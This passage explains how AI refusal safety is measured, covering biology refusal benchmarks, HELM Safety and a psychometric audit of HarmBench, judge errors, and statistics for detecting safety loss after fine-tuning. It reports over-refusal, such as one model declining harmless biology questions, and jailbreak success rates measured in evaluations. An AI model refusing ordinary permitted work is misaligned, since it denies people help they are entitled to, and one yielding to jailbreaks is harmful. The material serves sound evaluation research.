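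J counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct, even though a molecule that binds to a toxin might be the start of a treatment. Weidener and colleagues accept that experts would have to judge which refusals at the higher levels were justified. They also calculated J with the 15 should-refuse prompts in place of the dual-use ones. Grok 4.20 still came first, but Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0.13 to 0.92, and GPT-5.4 Mini fell from 0.38 to 0.06. Gemini refuses openly malicious requests but helps with most research on dangerous targets, which may be what a biologist wants. The evidence against using the plain refusal rate is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular ranking by J.

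Both measures also miss answers that give partial help with caveats. Gemini did this in 64.3% of its responses to dual-use prompts. DeepSeek R1 refused none of these prompts outright but gave only partial help in 36.2% of its responses. Nine of 18 leading models often gave partial help. Weidener and colleagues did not measure the usefulness of these partial answers, which could range from a full procedure with a disclaimer to harmless background.

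On the 15 should-refuse prompts, every refusal by an Anthropic model came from a filter in the company's service, so the test does not show what the model would have done without it. An open model that a developer fine-tunes and runs privately has no such filter unless the developer adds one. Comparing its refusal rate with that of a filtered commercial service would confuse refusals by the model with refusals by the filter.

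### BioTIER's separate sets

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) covers the same field with 542 prompts that fifteen specialists wrote by hand: 249 on the most dangerous topics, 149 on dual-use research and 144 on harmless biology. A model should refuse ordinary users the first two sets and answer the third. Unlike RefusalBench's groups, these sets are not matched. The harmless prompts tend to be shorter and more conceptual, so a model could partly tell them apart from the others by style.

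Across 52 models, the refusal rate on the 398 risky prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. Most of the harmless prompts it refused were close to a dangerous subject.

The overall rates did not show a weakness in one theme, which the team keeps anonymous for safety. That theme accounted for 42% to 45% of the risky prompts that the four most cautious models answered, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it. A benchmark without that theme would have given the four models even better scores and would not have revealed the weakness.

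Kimi K2.6 refused 94.6% of the prompts in one biology benchmark, RefusalBench, but fewer than 30% of the risky prompts in another, BioTIER. The tasks, settings and judges all differed, so the gap has no single obvious cause. Results can also depend on the test date. When Marshall and colleagues re-ran four commercial models within weeks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate had risen by 28 points, while GPT-5.5's had fallen by 15 and Grok 4.20's by 12. A developer who compares a fine-tuned model with its original through a company's service should test both at about the same time.

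### A coverage table for a medical assistant

A coverage table lists the harms, risk levels and formats that a safety claim speaks of and counts the prompts for each combination. Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a chat model to answer patients' questions. The claim is that, in single questions in English or French and in long English conversations, the assistant still:

- refuses requests for methods of self-harm;
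- refuses to help anyone poison or secretly drug another person;
- refuses to write false medical claims;
- answers legitimate questions about the same subjects.

The developer takes the three harms from the three refusals. The last item also requires harmless prompts, so the developer uses three levels of risk. A harmless prompt might be a question about the warning signs of an overdose. An unclear one might be a question about dose limits from someone who gives no reason for asking. In a harmful one, the user states a harmful purpose. Three harms, three levels and three formats make 27 cells.

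The developer takes the harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, because its rules require a clear harmful intention. All ten of its self-harm prompts are suitable. If two of its prompts on violent crime involve poisoning and five of those on false common knowledge are medical, the developer has 17 harmful prompts, or 34 with a French translation of each. The developer leaves out the ten prompts on medical advice, because SORRY-Bench counts answering them as a failure and a medical assistant is meant to answer them. The developer also writes 30 harmless questions in English, for a total of 64 prompts.

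| Harm | Risk level | Single question, English | Single question, French | Long conversation, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | Harmless | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| | Unclear | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Harmful | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Poisoning or drugging others | Harmless | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| | Unclear | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Harmful | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| False medical claims | Harmless | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| | Unclear | 0 | 0 | 0 |
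| | Harmful | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Only nine of the 27 cells contain prompts. There are no long conversations, no unclear requests and no harmless questions in French. The assistant could refuse all 34 harmful prompts and still give dangerous answers in a long conversation with a distressed patient.

The developer should probably write more prompts for that cell first. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found that health benchmarks systematically omit mental health crises in conversation, vulnerable patients and the management of chronic disease. The developer also has to decide in advance what counts as a good answer to the unclear requests. For self-harm, it may be safe information and an offer of support rather than a refusal or full compliance, and a judge limited to "refused" and "helped" could not grade that properly.

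Some of the filled cells also provide only weak evidence. Two prompts are very little evidence of how the model handles requests about poisoning. The French prompts are machine translations, so the 34 harmful prompts contain only 17 different requests. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) notes that people often express thoughts of self-harm through idiom and indirection, which a translated English command is unlikely to capture. The same survey found no self-harm data in Hausa, a major West African language, so for some languages a developer would have to create this data from scratch.

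A table like this can only reveal gaps among the harms that someone has listed. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) examined 174 categories from 17 safety systems, benchmarks and policies, and found none for ongoing harm that another person is doing to the user. For example, a patient might mention that a relative is withholding their medication. No standard category would prompt the developer to test for this, and a refusal would not help the patient. Clinicians and records of real questions are better sources for such cases than another benchmark's list.

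Checking coverage on more dimensions would reveal more gaps but require more prompts. Marshall and colleagues checked BioTIER's coverage by type of organism, directness, tone, length and the apparent skill of the user, among other features, and then wrote new prompts to fill the gaps. For the medical assistant, ten prompts in each of the 27 cells would come to 270, and adding three levels of user expertise would raise that to 810. The developer can keep the number manageable by using only the dimensions that the claim mentions.

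The developer can also narrow the claim. The current prompts could support a statement that the assistant refused a small set of openly harmful single-turn questions in English and French and answered harmless ones in English. The developer would need to test long conversations before making a claim about them.

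## Whether HarmBench's single score measures one thing

SORRY-Bench's overall rate is an average over 44 categories, and some leaderboards average over whole data sets. HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives each model a single score between 0 and 1, where higher means safer. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) calculates this score as the plain average of the model's scores on five data sets. HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and AnthropicRedTeam contain harmful requests or attempts to provoke harmful answers. XSTest mixes harmful requests with harmless ones, and BBQ consists of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes.

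The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, collected the scores of six well-known models in November 2025.

| Model | Average of five | HarmBench | Range of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 to 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.93 to 0.99 |
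| DeepSeek R1 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.95 to 0.98 |
| Grok 4 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.92 to 0.97 |

The six models differ by up to 0.58 on HarmBench and by no more than 0.08 on any other data set. But HarmBench makes up only a fifth of the average, so Grok 4 scores 0.84 overall despite scoring 0.40 on HarmBench. A fine-tuned model whose HarmBench score fell from 0.90 to 0.65 would lose only 0.05 overall if its other scores stayed the same. Kaiyom and colleagues warn that the leaderboard cannot establish that a model is safe, because its tests do not cover every risk.

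An average of five such different data sets obviously mixes several things, but HarmBench on its own might not, since all its prompts are harmful requests. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues tested this with methods from psychometrics, the science of designing and checking tests of mental abilities.

### From a score to a claim

A construct is an attribute that testers can't observe directly and have to infer from results. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) contrasts mathematical reasoning, which is a construct, with accuracy on textbook linear algebra questions, which a tester can count. A tester can also count how many of HarmBench's requests a model declined, but the model's general tendency to decline harmful requests is a construct, which Stewart and colleagues call "harmful refusal".

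The reasoning from HarmBench's score to what it is meant to measure has three parts: data, a claim and a warrant. The data are the passes and failures on individual prompts. The claim is that a model with a higher score refuses harmful requests more consistently. The warrant, which connects the two, is that a single tendency to refuse harmful requests produces the passes and failures. If several tendencies produce them, the score combines those tendencies, and a model with a higher score may be worse at refusing some kinds of request.

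Kaiyom and colleagues chose HarmBench to measure how well jailbreaks work and never claimed that it measures a single tendency. The audit therefore tests an interpretation that readers of the leaderboard might make. Such interpretations often go unchecked. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with 29 experts and found recurring weaknesses in what the benchmarks measured and how they scored it.

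Truong and Koyejo (2026) caution in *AI Measurement Science* that different underlying structures can produce the same pattern of responses. Test results can therefore be strong evidence against a single construct without showing which constructs exist instead.

### Three saturated data sets

Four of the five data sets bear on refusal: HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful part of XSTest. Stewart and colleagues took the leaderboard's results for 81 models in June 2026. Two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, had graded each answer on a five-point scale, and the team counted an answer as a pass only if both gave it the top grade.

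Even by this strict rule, the mean pass rates on three of the four data sets were between 0.92 and 0.94, which left too little variation to show whether the results reflected one tendency or several. HarmBench's mean pass rate was 0.67, so the team could analyse only that data set further.

Saturation depends on which models are tested, so these three sets, like AdvBench, may still be useful for screening a fine-tuned model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, a database entry on the same 81 models, marks HarmBench as saturated too. This label fits GPT-5's score of 0.98 but not the wide spread of scores among the other models.

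Stewart and colleagues analysed 398 of HarmBench's 400 prompts. Of these, 199 are direct harmful requests with few near-duplicates, 99 are contextual requests, which place the harmful request in a longer scenario, and 100 ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text. HarmBench combined its requests with 16 attack methods, but HELM Safety sends them without an attack, so its scores measure how models respond to plain requests.

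### How item response theory works

Suppose models refuse 95% of one group of prompts and 60% of another. The two groups may test different tendencies, or they may test the same tendency at different difficulties. Item response theory, a standard method for analysing exams, helps distinguish these explanations. It estimates each prompt's difficulty together with each model's tendency to refuse, which corresponds to a test-taker's ability in an exam.

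The two-parameter version gives the probability P that a model passes a prompt:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the prompt's difficulty, and a is the prompt's discrimination, which determines how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the prompt's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73% when a is 1 and 95% when a is 3. If its ability is one unit lower, the chances are 27% and 5%. A prompt with high discrimination separates strict models from lax ones more clearly.

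A computer estimates all these values together from the table of passes and failures. The one-dimensional analysis gives each model a single θ and assumes that two models with the same θ have the same chance of passing any prompt, so it cannot represent one being stricter about direct requests and the other about copyright. The three-dimensional analysis gives each model separate θs for direct, contextual and copyright requests, and puts the θ for each prompt's type into the formula.

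### One dimension against three

Stewart and colleagues hid a random fifth of the results, fitted each version to the rest and used it to predict the hidden ones. They repeated this with five random splits. They measured error by log-loss, the average of −ln(q), where q is the predicted probability of the outcome that occurred. Lower is better, and giving every outcome a 50% chance would score 0.693. The last column of the table converts each log-loss into a typical value of q (its geometric mean).

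| Analysis | Log-loss on hidden results | Typical q |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension, equal discrimination for all prompts | 0.330 | 72% |
| One dimension, two parameters | 0.470 | 63% |
| One dimension, three parameters | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three dimensions, by kind of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven dimensions, by subject | 0.255 | 77% |

The three-parameter version, which adds a minimum chance of passing each prompt, was the best of the one-dimensional versions. The three-dimensional analysis beat it in all five splits, though the improvement in the typical q was modest, from 72% to 77%. Seven dimensions, one for each of HarmBench's subject categories, did slightly better than three, so the results reject a single dimension but don't show how many there are.

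The figure of 0.470 probably reflects an error in estimation. The equal-discrimination version is a special case of the two-parameter version, so the two-parameter version should fit the visible results at least as well, but the published statistics show a much worse fit. The fair comparison is therefore with 0.322, the figure Stewart and colleagues emphasise.

### How much of the difference is copyright

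Across the 81 models, the abilities for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.785. Copyright ability correlated at 0.603 with contextual ability and only 0.451 with direct ability. So a model that is strict about direct requests is usually strict about contextual ones, but its copyright results are much harder to predict.

Stewart and colleagues plausibly suggest that whether a model reproduces protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training. A model that never learned a passage cannot recite it, so it can pass the prompt without refusing. A quarter of the HarmBench score therefore depends largely on memorisation.

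The team then removed the copyright prompts and compared one dimension with two, using five new splits. Separating direct from contextual requests reduced the log-loss from 0.293 to 0.278, and two dimensions did better in every split. The gain is only about a quarter of the earlier one. The team also reports it only against the two-parameter one-dimensional version, which had performed badly on the full set.

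The evidence that HarmBench measures something besides refusal is therefore strong for copyright and weaker for the difference between direct and contextual requests. Stewart and colleagues also do not call direct and contextual requests distinct constructs.

### Matched models from different developers

If a single tendency to refuse decides the results, two models with the same tendency should have the same chance of passing a given prompt, whoever built them. Psychometricians call it differential item functioning when equally able members of two groups have different chances of answering the same question correctly.

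Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, the only two developers with at least eight models each. They sorted the models into three bands of ability and compared the two developers' odds of passing each prompt within each band. In an invented example, 6 of 8 OpenAI models and 2 of 4 Anthropic models in one band pass a prompt. The odds are 6 to 2 for OpenAI and 2 to 2 for Anthropic, so the odds ratio is 3. They then used a standard formula, the Mantel-Haenszel estimate, to combine the results from the three bands into one ratio for each prompt.

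With 398 prompts, some large ratios will occur by chance, so the team simulated 5,000 sets of results with no developer differences and chose a cutoff that only 5% of the sets exceeded on any prompt. Thirteen real prompts exceeded the cutoff when the team matched models on a single overall ability, but only one did when they matched models separately on direct, contextual and copyright ability. A second statistical method flagged 17 prompts under the single score and two under the separate scores.

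A score that blends separate abilities could produce this pattern. Suppose one developer's models are stricter about direct requests and the other's are stricter about copyright. Models with equal totals would then differ on individual prompts, and matching them on each kind of request separately would remove most of the differences. The result does not prove this explanation, because the separate abilities are estimated from the same prompts, so matching on them may also have removed real differences between developers.

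Closed models passed 77.6% of the prompts on average, and open models passed 50.7%. The test checks each prompt for a difference between the two groups after matching them on overall ability, rather than comparing these averages, and no prompt exceeded the cutoff.

The data have other weaknesses. Models from one developer share training methods, so the 81 models provide less evidence than 81 independent ones would. GPT-4o judged answers from itself and other OpenAI models. The analysis also counted any mistakes by the two judges as passes or failures. The strict threshold treats an answer one step below the top grade the same as complete instructions for causing harm. Google, which competes with both developers, funded the audit, though the data and code are public.

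### When a blended score can still rank models

Someone defending a benchmark can reply that a composite score doesn't have to measure one thing. Stewart and colleagues accept that such a score can rank models on overall safety, and that this is enough for some purposes. The three abilities in HarmBench are positively correlated with one another, so a model with a much higher total is usually stricter in general.

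Two other analyses support this. The Stanford AIMS Lab fitted a single ability for each model to HELM Safety's HarmBench results and predicted the responses it had held back. In about 92% of random pairs of one pass and one failure, the predicted chance of passing was higher for the pass. Part of that success comes from knowing which prompts are easy, so the figure overstates how well a single ability describes the models.

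In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.89 between models' abilities on HarmBench and on SORRY-Bench. Their HarmBench set had 296 prompts, which suggests that they left out the copyright requests. Without those requests, HarmBench's total seems to rank models much as SORRY-Bench, another broad refusal test, does.

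*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) mentions the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. The score adds up five signs that need not rise and fall together, and the total is useful because each sign matters. A developer could defend a composite safety score in the same way, after deciding which parts belong in it and how much each should count. HarmBench's total gives copyright a quarter of the weight, which few developers would choose for a measure of refusal.

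A composite score may be good enough for shortlisting models, where large differences matter most. It is much weaker support for the claim that fine-tuning left a model's refusals intact, because that claim covers each kind of request.

### Whether safety tests agree with one another

Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks of capability and safety and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. They dropped eight benchmarks that were saturated or gave unreliable rankings. Tests of the same capability, such as reasoning, generally ranked the models similarly, but tests of refusal often did not. Some pairs of refusal tests had correlations near or below zero.

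Some of the disagreement comes from test format. Benchmarks with the same format tended to rank models alike even when they covered different subjects. One multiple-choice refusal test, for example, grouped with other multiple-choice tests and not with the refusal tests in which a model judge graded free-form answers. Refusal tests may cover different harms, so weak agreement does not show that any one test is bad. But a good score on one is poor evidence of how a model would score on the others unless someone has checked that they agree.

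Tests of refusal and over-refusal disagreed more systematically. Desai and colleagues scored both so that higher was better and found an average correlation of −0.42, meaning that models that refused more harmful requests tended to answer fewer harmless ones. The trade-off was weaker among models released from October 2024 onward (−0.30) than among earlier ones (−0.51).

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a stronger trade-off, with correlations from −0.67 to −0.77, when they compared HarmBench and SORRY-Bench with OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no trade-off across 21 open models. The studies used different models and prompts. The trade-off is probably strongest when harmless prompts are hard to tell from harmful ones.

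Averaging the two kinds of test can cancel out much of the information in both. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ranked models by their average score on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, then checked how well 25 selected prompts could reproduce that ranking. The correlation was 0.79. It rose to 0.96 when they reversed OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing its harmless requests raised the score. The reversed average comes closer to measuring one thing, strictness, but it would be a bad target for a developer because a model that refuses everything would get the top score.

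The HELM Safety average includes BBQ. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy resemble rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests. A fine-tuned model that had improved at reasoning could therefore gain points on BBQ that offset a small drop in refusals in the average.

### An unchanged total after fine-tuning

The same offsetting can happen within HarmBench. In an invented example, a developer tests a model on 400 prompts like HarmBench's before and after fine-tuning it on company documents.

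| Kind of request | Prompts | Passed before | Passed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 200 | 180 | 160 |
| Contextual | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Copyright | 100 | 50 | 70 |
| Total | 400 | 300 | 300 |

The score is 75% both times, so the developer could truthfully report that fine-tuning did not change it. But the model now helps with 40 direct harmful requests instead of 20. The improvement on copyright may only mean that fine-tuning made the model forget some memorised text.

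The audit's correlations cannot rule out such a change because they describe differences between models, not changes in one model during fine-tuning. Models that are strict about direct requests are usually strict about contextual ones, but Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken refusals unevenly. Even if HarmBench had turned out to have a single dimension, the developer would need separate results for each kind of request before and after fine-tuning.

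*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to ask what a developer claims, what it tested and whether the two match. In the example, the direct and contextual rows are the relevant evidence for a claim that the model's refusals are intact, and the direct row contradicts that claim. The developer should also report the copyright results separately from the refusal rate.

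## How many prompts a comparison needs, from o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Two equally safe models will often get different scores on a refusal benchmark, because each score depends partly on which prompts the benchmark happens to include. Anyone who claims that one model refuses more reliably than another therefore has to show that the gap is larger than chance would usually produce. A 2024 comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet serves as a worked example. Newer models have replaced both, but a developer can use the same calculations to compare a fine-tuned model with its original.

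### Two public test sets

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a way of training models to reason about written safety rules before they answer. OpenAI compared o1, which it had trained this way, with three other models and reported a "Pareto improvement on both under- and overrefusals", meaning that o1 gave fewer harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests.

The main figure showed results on two public prompt sets. XSTest's 250 safe prompts measured over-refusal, and StrongREJECT's 313 harmful prompts measured resistance to jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

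Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) asked in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* whether these two results alone could support the claim. They estimated the number of correct responses by counting pixels in the figure, so the counts in the table are approximate. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models had the same underlying rate. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

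| Test | o1 correct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet correct | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, 250 prompts | 232 (92.8%) | 222 (88.8%) | 0.12 |
| StrongREJECT, 313 prompts, automated grading | 274 (87.5%) | 247 (78.9%) | 0.004 |
| StrongREJECT, human grading | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |

For XSTest, the calculation starts with the pooled rate, which is the share of correct responses from both models together:

(232 + 222) / 500 = 0.908

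If both models had this underlying rate, the gap between their scores would have a standard error (its typical size from chance alone) of:

√(0.908 × 0.092 × (1/250 + 1/250)) ≈ 0.026

The observed gap is 0.928 − 0.888 = 0.04, or about 1.55 standard errors, which is less than the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. If the two models did not differ, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 12% of the time.

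The public results therefore do not establish that o1 over-refused less than Claude. Beyer and colleagues still consider OpenAI's overall finding sound, because OpenAI also tested the models on larger internal sets. They object that outside researchers have to rely on the public sets, which are too small for this comparison.

The XSTest result is also fragile. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), from the same month, gives o1 a score of 0.94 on XSTest, or about 235 prompts instead of 232, which lowers p to about 0.04. The two documents may describe slightly different versions of o1, but a claim should not depend on three prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is more informative than p, and with the estimated counts it runs from about 1 point in Claude's favour to 9 points in o1's favour.

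The error bars in OpenAI's figure show one standard deviation, so they are about half as wide as bars for a 95% interval. For XSTest, one-standard-deviation bars would run from about 91.2% to 94.4% for o1 and from 86.8% to 90.8% for Claude. They would not overlap, and a reader could mistake that for proof of a difference even though p is 0.12.

According to the system card, StrongREJECT scores measure how safely a model responds to the top 10% of jailbreak techniques for each prompt, so one prompt can earn a fraction of a point. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* points out that a formula for yes-or-no results tends to overstate the uncertainty of fractional scores. The p-values for StrongREJECT are therefore approximate and may be somewhat too high.

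### Automated and human grading

The choice of judge affected the StrongREJECT result more than this approximation did. The automated judge put o1 about 8.6 points ahead, while human graders put it only 2 points ahead. The automated judge scored both models too low, Claude by about 11 points and o1 by only 4.5. This error accounted for more than three quarters of the apparent gap.

More prompts would not have corrected this. A confidence interval accounts for chance in which prompts were selected, but it is calculated as if every grade were correct. If a judge is harsher on one model, a larger test gives a narrower interval around the wrong difference.

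Beyer and colleagues also compared two widely used judges on about 5.3 million answers from 25 models. The judges' disagreement varied by up to 24% between models, and varied noticeably even among four derived from Mistral 7B. A fine-tuned model and its original are similarly related, so a developer comparing them can't assume that the judge's errors will cancel out.

Scoring methods have also disagreed in studies of fine-tuning. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a search for explicit refusals and a safety classifier disagreed on about 11% of 91,090 answers to harmful prompts. Most of these answers contained no recognisable refusal, but the classifier rated them safe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), two judges often gave opposite trends for a very small Llama model during fine-tuning. Between the first and fifth passes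 over the data, one judge's scores showed less harm and the other's showed more compliance. Small models' answers can be incoherent, which may have made the judges less reliable.

Beyer and colleagues suggest that researchers check about 100 answers by hand whenever they propose a new attack or defence. For a fine-tuned model, the developer should check answers from both the original and the fine-tuned version, because a judge that works well on the first may misclassify answers from the second. A check of 100 answers is still imprecise. If the judge gets 5 of them wrong, its underlying error rate could be from about 2% to 11%. A check of this size can find a serious fault in the judge, but it can't confirm a difference of one or two percentage points.

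### An interval for one model

A single model's score has the same kind of uncertainty. Beyer and colleagues give the example of 75 successful jailbreaks in 150 attempts, which is an observed rate of 50% with a 95% interval from 41.7% to 58.3%.

This is a Clopper-Pearson interval, which contains every underlying rate that the result does not clearly contradict. If the underlying rate were at the upper limit, a test would produce 75 or fewer successes only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the lower limit, 75 or more would be equally rare. Beyer and colleagues introduce the interval with the words "given a uniform prior", but a Clopper-Pearson interval does not use a prior. A prior is an assumption about how likely each rate was before the test, and Bayesian intervals require one. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, the Bayesian interval for the same result is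 slightly narrower, at 0.421 to 0.579.

A common shortcut for a 95% confidence interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. The shortcut works well with thousands of prompts, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that it usually gives intervals that are too narrow when there are fewer than a few hundred. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

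The shortcut works especially badly for refusal tests because compliance rates are often close to zero. If a model helps with 2 of 100 harmful requests, the shortcut gives an interval from −0.7% to 4.7%, which includes impossible negative rates and has an upper limit that is too low. If the model helps with none, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never complies.

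Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for n prompts and an observed rate of p̂ is:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96, and the Wilson interval for 2 of 100 is 0.6% to 7.0%. The Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.2% to 7.0%. Bowyer and colleagues find Clopper-Pearson intervals reliable but often wider than necessary. The extra width is reasonable when the danger is overstating a model's safety. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) already reports Wilson intervals for its rates of unsafe answers.

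### When a model refuses every prompt

A model that refuses everything in a test still has an unknown compliance rate, but the number of prompts limits how high that rate could plausibly be. If the underlying rate is p, the chance that the model refuses n independent prompts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

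| Prompts, all refused | Upper limit on the compliance rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 520 | 0.6% |

For more than about 30 prompts, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of prompts. This limit is one-sided, with the whole 5% at the upper end. A two-sided interval puts only 2.5% there, so its upper limit is higher, about 31% for ten prompts.

The limits assume independent prompts, so they are higher when a benchmark contains near-duplicates. Counting AdvBench's 207 groups instead of its 520 prompts raises the limit from 0.6% to about 1.4%.

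Suppose the original and fine-tuned models both refuse all of the same 100 prompts. The fine-tuned model could still comply with such requests 25 times as often, for example if its compliance rate were 2.5% and the original's were 0.1%. A model that complies with 2.5% of such requests would refuse all 100 prompts about 8% of the time.

### Testing both models on the same prompts

Beyer and colleagues used a test that treats the two sets of results as independent, although both models answered the same prompts. Some prompts are harder than others for nearly every model, and a paired test removes much of this shared variation by comparing the models prompt by prompt.

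The exact McNemar test compares two models using only the prompts that one handles correctly and the other gets wrong, because the rest do not show which model is better. If the models are equally good, each prompt it uses is equally likely to favour either one.

Suppose 14 prompts favour o1 and 4 favour Claude. The number of ways for 18 coin tosses to produce 4 heads or fewer is:

1 + 18 + 153 + 816 + 3,060 = 4,048

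There are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible sequences, so the probability is about 0.015. Doubling it to allow for an equally uneven result in Claude's favour gives a p-value of about 0.03.

A split of 14 to 4 would produce o1's 10-prompt lead on XSTest, but so would other splits. The published totals fit each row of the table below.

| Only o1 correct | Only Claude correct | Both wrong | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
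| 10 | 0 | 18 | 0.002 |
| 14 | 4 | 14 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 10 | 8 | 0.10 |
| 28 | 18 | 0 | 0.18 |

The conclusion therefore depends on how much the two models' errors overlapped, which can't be worked out from the totals. An unpaired test was the sensible choice for outsiders who had only a figure to work from, but OpenAI had the individual answers and could have run the paired test.

Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends paired comparisons whenever practical, since they need no extra prompts. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured the benefit on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. An unpaired comparison typically needed about 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one to detect the same gap. Kotawala attributes the formula for unpaired comparisons to Miller, but Miller's formula for choosing the number of questions assumes pairing.

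A developer who fine-tunes a model can nearly always run a paired test, because both versions are available. If the developer also publishes the result for each prompt, readers can repeat the test and see which prompts had different results in the two versions.

### How many prompts detect a rise from 2% to 5%

Before testing, a developer can calculate how many prompts the test needs. The number depends on the smallest change that would matter and on the power, the probability that the test will detect such a change if it exists. Researchers often aim for 80% power.

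Suppose the original model complies with 2% of harmful requests, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 5%. For an unpaired test at the usual 0.05 threshold, the number of prompts per model is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 0.03²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket adds the variances of the two models' results, and the divisor is the square of the rise. The formula gives about 585, and a slightly more careful version using the pooled rate gives 588, so the developer needs about 590 prompts per model. Someone interested only in increases could use a one-sided test and would need about 460 per model.

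With fewer prompts, an unpaired two-sided test would often miss the rise:

| Prompts per model | Approximate chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 5% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 21% |
| 200 | 37% |
| 313 | 53% |
| 520 | 75% |
| 590 | 80% |

A developer using 100 prompts would miss a rise to 2.5 times the original rate about 80% of the time.

A paired test can need far fewer prompts. If the fine-tuned model complies with everything the original complied with, plus another 3% of the prompts, about 250 to 270 are enough. If the two models comply with entirely different prompts, pairing doesn't reduce the number, and the test needs about 600. The developer can estimate the overlap from a small trial or plan for the higher number.

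Kotawala warns that many statistical calculators make it easy to underestimate how many questions a comparison needs. They report the number for an unpaired test, which users then reduce to allow for pairing. With three of five common formulas and tools, the obvious reduction gives only half the correct number. In one example, it gave 515 questions when the comparison needed 1,028.

Sampling several answers to each prompt also helps. In a 198-question example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, moving from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The extra answers average out the randomness in a model's replies, but they cannot make up for a small or unrepresentative choice of questions, and they do not show whether another fine-tuning run would have produced the same model.

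### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A test that finds no significant change in refusals after fine-tuning does not show that fine-tuning preserved safety, because a test with few enough prompts will rarely find any significant change.

Suppose a developer gives the original and fine-tuned models the same 400 harmful requests. The original helps with 8 of them (2%) and the fine-tuned model with 12 (3%). Seven requests that the original refused now get help, and three that it helped with now get a refusal. The exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.34, which is far from significant. But the observed rise is 1 point with a standard error of about 0.8 points, and a one-sided 95% upper limit for the true rise is:

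1 + 1.645 × 0.79 ≈ 2.3 points

The fine-tuned model's compliance rate could therefore be more than double the original's. The test detected no loss of safety but did not rule one out.

A non-inferiority test deals with this by assuming that the fine-tuned model is worse by at least a set margin. The developer chooses the margin beforehand, as the largest acceptable rise in compliance, and can claim that refusals held up only if the upper limit for the rise is below it. In the example, the fine-tuned model would pass with a margin of 3 points and fail with a margin of 2.

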